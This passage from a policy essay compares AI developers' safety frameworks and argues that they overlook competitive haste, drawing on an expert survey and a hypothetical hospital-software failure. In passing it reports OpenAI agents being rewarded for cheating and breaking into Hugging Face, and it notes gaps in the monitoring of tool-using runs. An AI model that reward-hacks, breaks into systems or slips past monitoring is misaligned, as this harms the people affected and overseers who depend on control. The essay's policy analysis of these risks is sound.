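Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The Hugging Face incident somewhat supports his doubts. OpenAI describes the internal model mainly responsible as comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to Sol. Scale is not the same as perplexity, and the two models may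 not have run equally often, but the difference suggests that a single number may be a poor guide to how dangerously a model will behave.

Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. A firm could obey the limit and still compete by using more reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which OpenAI's agents were rewarded for cheating.

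## What current catastrophic-risk threat models cover and leave out

OpenAI already had a frontier safety framework, its published rules on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) closely tracks three capabilities: helping with biological and chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. For each one, it describes how severe harm could occur and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too.

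In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise these rules. It was still applying them on 1 September, when it classed Astra as its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to its *Path to Astra*. In May it had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet two sets of legal rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice gives developers of general-purpose AI a way to show they comply with European law.

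The table compares the main culprits and harms in the third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last updated in July, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Shah and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the DeepMind framework. The last two rows of the table are based on OpenAI's account of its own legal duties.

| Developer or law | Culprits | Harms | Are the developer's own incentives a hazard? |
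|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Malicious users, thieves of model weights, misaligned AI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, runaway AI research; manipulation and loss of control added in 2026 | No, but a rival's weak safeguards can justify changing its own |
| Anthropic | Novices, expert teams, states, malicious insiders, misaligned AI | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, very fast automated research | Not as something to test for, but competition limits what it promises |
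| Google DeepMind, as Shah and colleagues describe it | Malicious users, thieves of model weights, misaligned AI | Severe harm through misuse, such as cyberattacks, or through misalignment | Yes, as a driver of structural risk, which the paper leaves out |
| EU code of practice | Attackers, propagandists, AI that escapes control | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Not among the four named risks |
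| California's SB 53 | Attackers, AI that escapes control | Single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Not among the named harms |

Legislators evidently passed a law because they did not trust developers to do all this voluntarily, but the rules still direct developers to look for attackers and dangerous models.

Anthropic's threat model comes closest to treating a developer's own managers as a risk. It recommends controls on malicious insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", once AI can automate the work of the company's researchers. This covers an executive who misuses the model on purpose, but not one who releases it too early because a rival is about to overtake the company, which is probably a more common problem.

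### Haste between the categories

Shah and colleagues set structural risks aside for two reasons. The category is much larger, and each risk in it often needs its own remedy. The remedies also often require new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot create alone. Both reasons are fair in a paper about technical methods. Shah and colleagues also call for common standards to prevent a race to the bottom on safety. They say better alignment methods would help governments, because regulators could then require models to follow broadly worded rules.

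A single firm's haste, as with Uber's disabled emergency brake, is not a structural risk under DeepMind's definition. If a developer shortens its tests to beat a rival and its model then causes a disaster, the harm isn't misuse either, because no user wanted it. An analyst would have to classify the failure as misalignment or a mistake, and neither category includes the firm's reason for cutting the tests. Shah and colleagues do not claim their four areas cover everything, but a planner who used them as a checklist could easily miss haste as a cause.

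Current threat models also leave out mistakes by AI systems, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should make severe harm from such mistakes much less likely. This holds only if developers do the testing, and commercial pressure may sometimes keep them from doing it.

### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework and came back

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion. A model would have reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, when it adopted five criteria for the risks it tracks most closely:

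- Analysts can trace how the harm would come about.
- Tests can measure the capability behind it.
- It would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Nobody could have done it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- It would strike at once, or nobody could remedy it.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet the criteria and that many of its dangers needed a society-wide response. It kept its ban on using its products for political manipulation and continued to investigate influence operations. Experts disagreed about the new framework, and Fortune (2025) reported that some praised its clearer risk categories. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the need for a wider response did not excuse the company from making its own. He also consulted OpenAI's o3 model, which recommended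 restoring persuasion at least as a subject of research, but this is weak evidence because chatbots often agree with the person asking.

Thirteen months later, OpenAI listed "harmful manipulation" among the four risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, probably because the EU code names it. Google DeepMind had added manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and has set no capability levels for manipulation, though it has for the other three risks. It prefers to look for abuse after release. A good argument for this is that propaganda's success depends on the audience and on how the message reaches it, which a test of the model alone can't reproduce.

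OpenAI's examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. These are mainly the work of propagandists, and a chatbot trained by its own maker to flatter customers fits poorly among them.

The five criteria would exclude most harm from ordinary incentives. Spammers were filling the web with junk well before 2021, and the effects of flattery build up gradually. A permanent loss of human control through many separate business decisions would be severe enough, but it might fail the measurement criterion, because a developer can test whether a model is able to run a company but not how many companies will let it.

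### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The reasoning is that blocking an attacker achieves little if he can get the same help elsewhere. The conditions make the clause stricter than a simple right to copy the least careful firm, but they have two weaknesses. First, they can allow a developer to weaken its safeguards a lot. If one developer's safeguards stop 90% of misuse attempts and a rival's stop 30%, the first developer could lower its own to 35% and still have the stronger safeguards, and it could lower them again if the rival did. Second,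 small increases in risk can add up. If ten developers each relaxed a safeguard and added 1% to the overall risk, each could call its contribution negligible, although the total would have risen by about 10%.

Anthropic's earlier policy promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. It still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons.

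Anthropic has also made some commitments that apply when it can be confident that its rivals are meeting the same standard, so its safeguards can rise when rivals are careful. In a race where each firm would rather be cautious if the others were, this kind of commitment is more useful than OpenAI's clause, which can lower safeguards when a rival is careless. However, it requires someone to check what the other firms are doing.

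In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, considers it better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both companies clearly know that competition affects how careful they can be, and they use that knowledge to decide what to promise, but neither lists competition among the hazards it assesses before a release.

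### What 272 experts thought about competition

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked specialists to compare competition with other dangers. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. It began with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round.

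The experts assessed the 24 kinds of risk in the AI Risk Repository, each rating only those in their own field. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, once assuming no new precautions and once assuming "pragmatic" precautions that were worth their cost.

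| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe without new precautions | Chance with pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

"Competitive dynamics" means that companies or states race to develop and use AI, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts rated it as severe as deliberate attacks on average, but somewhat less likely to end in catastrophe. The margins of error overlap, so the difference in likelihood is uncertain.

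The experts also expected precautions to reduce the danger from competition by more than half. Competition started with a lower rating than weapons and cyberattacks and fell at least as far, so the tendency Saeri and colleagues warn about, that high ratings have further to fall, can't explain this result. Perhaps the experts thought ordinary regulation could restrain companies more easily than criminals.

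However, when all the experts chose their three top concerns from the full list, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. Competition was not among the five most common choices. Specialists in competition may know more about it, or they may have entered that field because it already worried them.

The two ratings also can't show what share of the harm attacks and competition would each cause, because competition can help cause an attack. If a company rushes out a model to beat its rivals and a terrorist then uses it to make a weapon, the same deaths could count under both headings.

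The probabilities may be too high. The experts rated 18 of the 24 risks at least 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% or more (1 − 0.9^18). Saeri and colleagues caution against combining the figures this way because the risks probably share causes. They also acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that subject experts often give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good records. The financial threshold for a global catastrophe is also fairly low, at about half of Meta's 2025 revenue.

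The study is still a useful check on the frameworks because it shows that many specialists take seriously a hazard for which the leading developers have no test. It doesn't establish that competition is as dangerous as terrorism.

### One failure with two culprits

The precautions taken against a harm depend heavily on who or what is assumed to cause it. In a hypothetical case, a software company uses an AI agent to maintain the prescription software that 200 hospitals rely on. One night an update erases the prescription records at all 200, and some patients get the wrong drugs.

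In one version of the loss, a criminal gang used an AI model to find a weakness in the company's network, added its own code to the update and demanded a ransom. In the other, the company's agent wrote a faulty update, and a manager skipped the usual two-week trial to deliver it before a competitor could.

| Safeguard | If the culprit is the gang | If the culprit is the hurried supplier |
|---|---|---|
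| Training AI models to refuse to help with attacks | Makes the break-in harder | No effect, because nobody asks for an attack |
| Checking the identity of AI customers | May exclude the gang | No effect, because the supplier is a genuine customer |
| Rejecting updates without the supplier's digital signature | Stops code added after signing | No effect, because the supplier signs the faulty update |
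| A trial that managers can't skip | May reveal the added code | Probably reveals the fault |
| Updating ten hospitals first | Limits the damage, unless the gang delays the erasure | Limits the damage to those ten if the fault appears at once |
| Keeping copies of the records offline | Speeds recovery | Speeds recovery |

A planner who expected the gang would probably choose the first three safeguards, none of which would affect the supplier.

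The supplier's contract can also make skipping the trial profitable, but an analyst who studied only the gang would have no reason to read it. Suppose skipping the trial is worth $300,000 to the supplier and carries a 1% chance of a failure that costs the hospitals $100 million. The expected harm is $1 million. But if the contract limits the supplier's liability to $5 million, its own expected loss is only $50,000, so it gains $250,000 on average by skipping the trial. The limit would have to exceed $30 million before the trial became worthwhile for the supplier.

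### Adding incentives to a threat model

Threat modelers could record a motive and a beneficiary for every scenario. Motive is hard to establish because few managers will write down that they cut a test to beat a rival. The beneficiary is easier to identify because budgets and contracts contain much of the evidence.

A reviewer could also ask who would profit if somebody skipped a given safeguard, and sometimes estimate by how much. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A team that spent $1 million on running AI agents could save about $200,000 by leaving the monitoring out. A reviewer could have looked for this incentive beforehand, though its existence does not prove that OpenAI failed to monitor its tests in order to save money.

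The people who approve a release also have a stake in it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. OpenAI already recognises this problem in outsiders. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a programme in which four organisations evaluate OpenAI's safeguards under rules that cover conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. Similar disclosures by managers would add little, because everyone knows they want the company to succeed. It would be more useful to give someone without a stake in the launch the power to delay it.

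Harm spread thinly across many people needs a different kind of measurement. California's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident. If a chatbot update led 100 million people to waste $20 each on bad purchases, the total loss would be $2 billion, but there would be no single incident to report.

Companies could look for such effects by giving an update to some users before others and comparing the two groups. Detecting small effects requires very large groups. If an update raised the share of users who put off seeing a doctor from 1.0% to 1.1%, a study would need about 160,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Among 100 million users, that increase would mean 100,000 more people putting off seeing a doctor. A large chatbot company has enough users for such a study, but outside researchers rarely have access to that many, so regulators might have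 to require the comparison or obtain access to the data.

Saeri and colleagues favour regulation, liability, compulsory insurance and transparency because these would make developers bear more of the costs that now fall on the public. They did not study which measures would work. Insurance could help where a company has too few assets to pay for the damage it might do, since the insurer would cover more of the loss and charge for it in advance. But insurers have almost no data on AI catastrophes, and a large enough catastrophe could bankrupt them too.

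Incident reports would be more informative if they stated which safeguard was missing, what it would have cost and who decided to do without it. Those details would also help someone sue the company. Aviation regulators address a similar conflict by giving pilots who report their own mistakes limited protection from penalties. AI regulators could do the same for minor failures, though victims would have good reason to object if the protection covered serious ones.

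### The defence of narrow threat models

AI developers have a reasonable case for leaving harms from ordinary incentives out of their threat models, because nobody can devise a test for a company's ambition as they can for a narrower threat. To test for help with making a pathogen, for example, biologists can write questions about the steps involved and check whether a model answers them.

Clear thresholds also make it harder to ignore a bad result. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that developers' policies share, including test schedules and conditions for halting development. On 7 August 2026, for example, OpenAI decided that the model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and a significant number of training and testing jobs stayed on hold until they met a stricter security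 standard. A general warning that competition was making the company careless would probably not have stopped any particular job.

Broader threat models could also leave too few people working on each risk. A team of 20 could assign five people to each of four risks, but less than one to each of the 24 risks in the Delphi study. Anthropic gives a similar reason for limiting its policy to the catastrophic risks it considers most important and dealing with other concerns elsewhere.

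This is a good argument against asking weapons experts to study advertising markets, but a weaker one against studying incentives at all, because auditors, directors or regulators could do that work without taking anyone away from the tests. OpenAI's narrow focus also left gaps in its monitoring. Before the Hugging Face incident, it concentrated on monitoring the training and internal use that it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which models used tools. An inquiry into which safeguards were missing, and who saved money or time as a result, would also have been narrow.

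OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should need a structured safety document before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a document may be a suitable place to explain why nobody would abandon the promised safeguards if the project fell behind schedule. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had organised the company's safeguards by stage, from research to public release, but it still named misuse and misalignment as the two dangers for the public release stage.

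### Precautions that do not need a culprit

Some precautions work whoever causes the harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks. DeepMind's plans, as set out by Shah and colleagues, similarly include using AI to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers can exploit them. A repaired system is safer from a criminal, a foreign state or an AI agent that has escaped from a test. Stocks of protective equipment are equally useful whether a terrorist or a careless laboratory starts an epidemic.

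Resilience avoids much of the argument about whom to fear, and it can help even when the forecast is wrong. But organisations often put off this work, as many did with fixing the weaknesses that hackers exploited in autumn 2026. Resilience also helps less against irreversible harm, such as mass deaths or a permanent loss of control, and it mainly limits damage rather than removing the cause. Offline copies would restore the 200 hospitals' records whether the gang or the supplier had erased them, but the hospitals would still have to find out which one was responsible to prevent a repeat.
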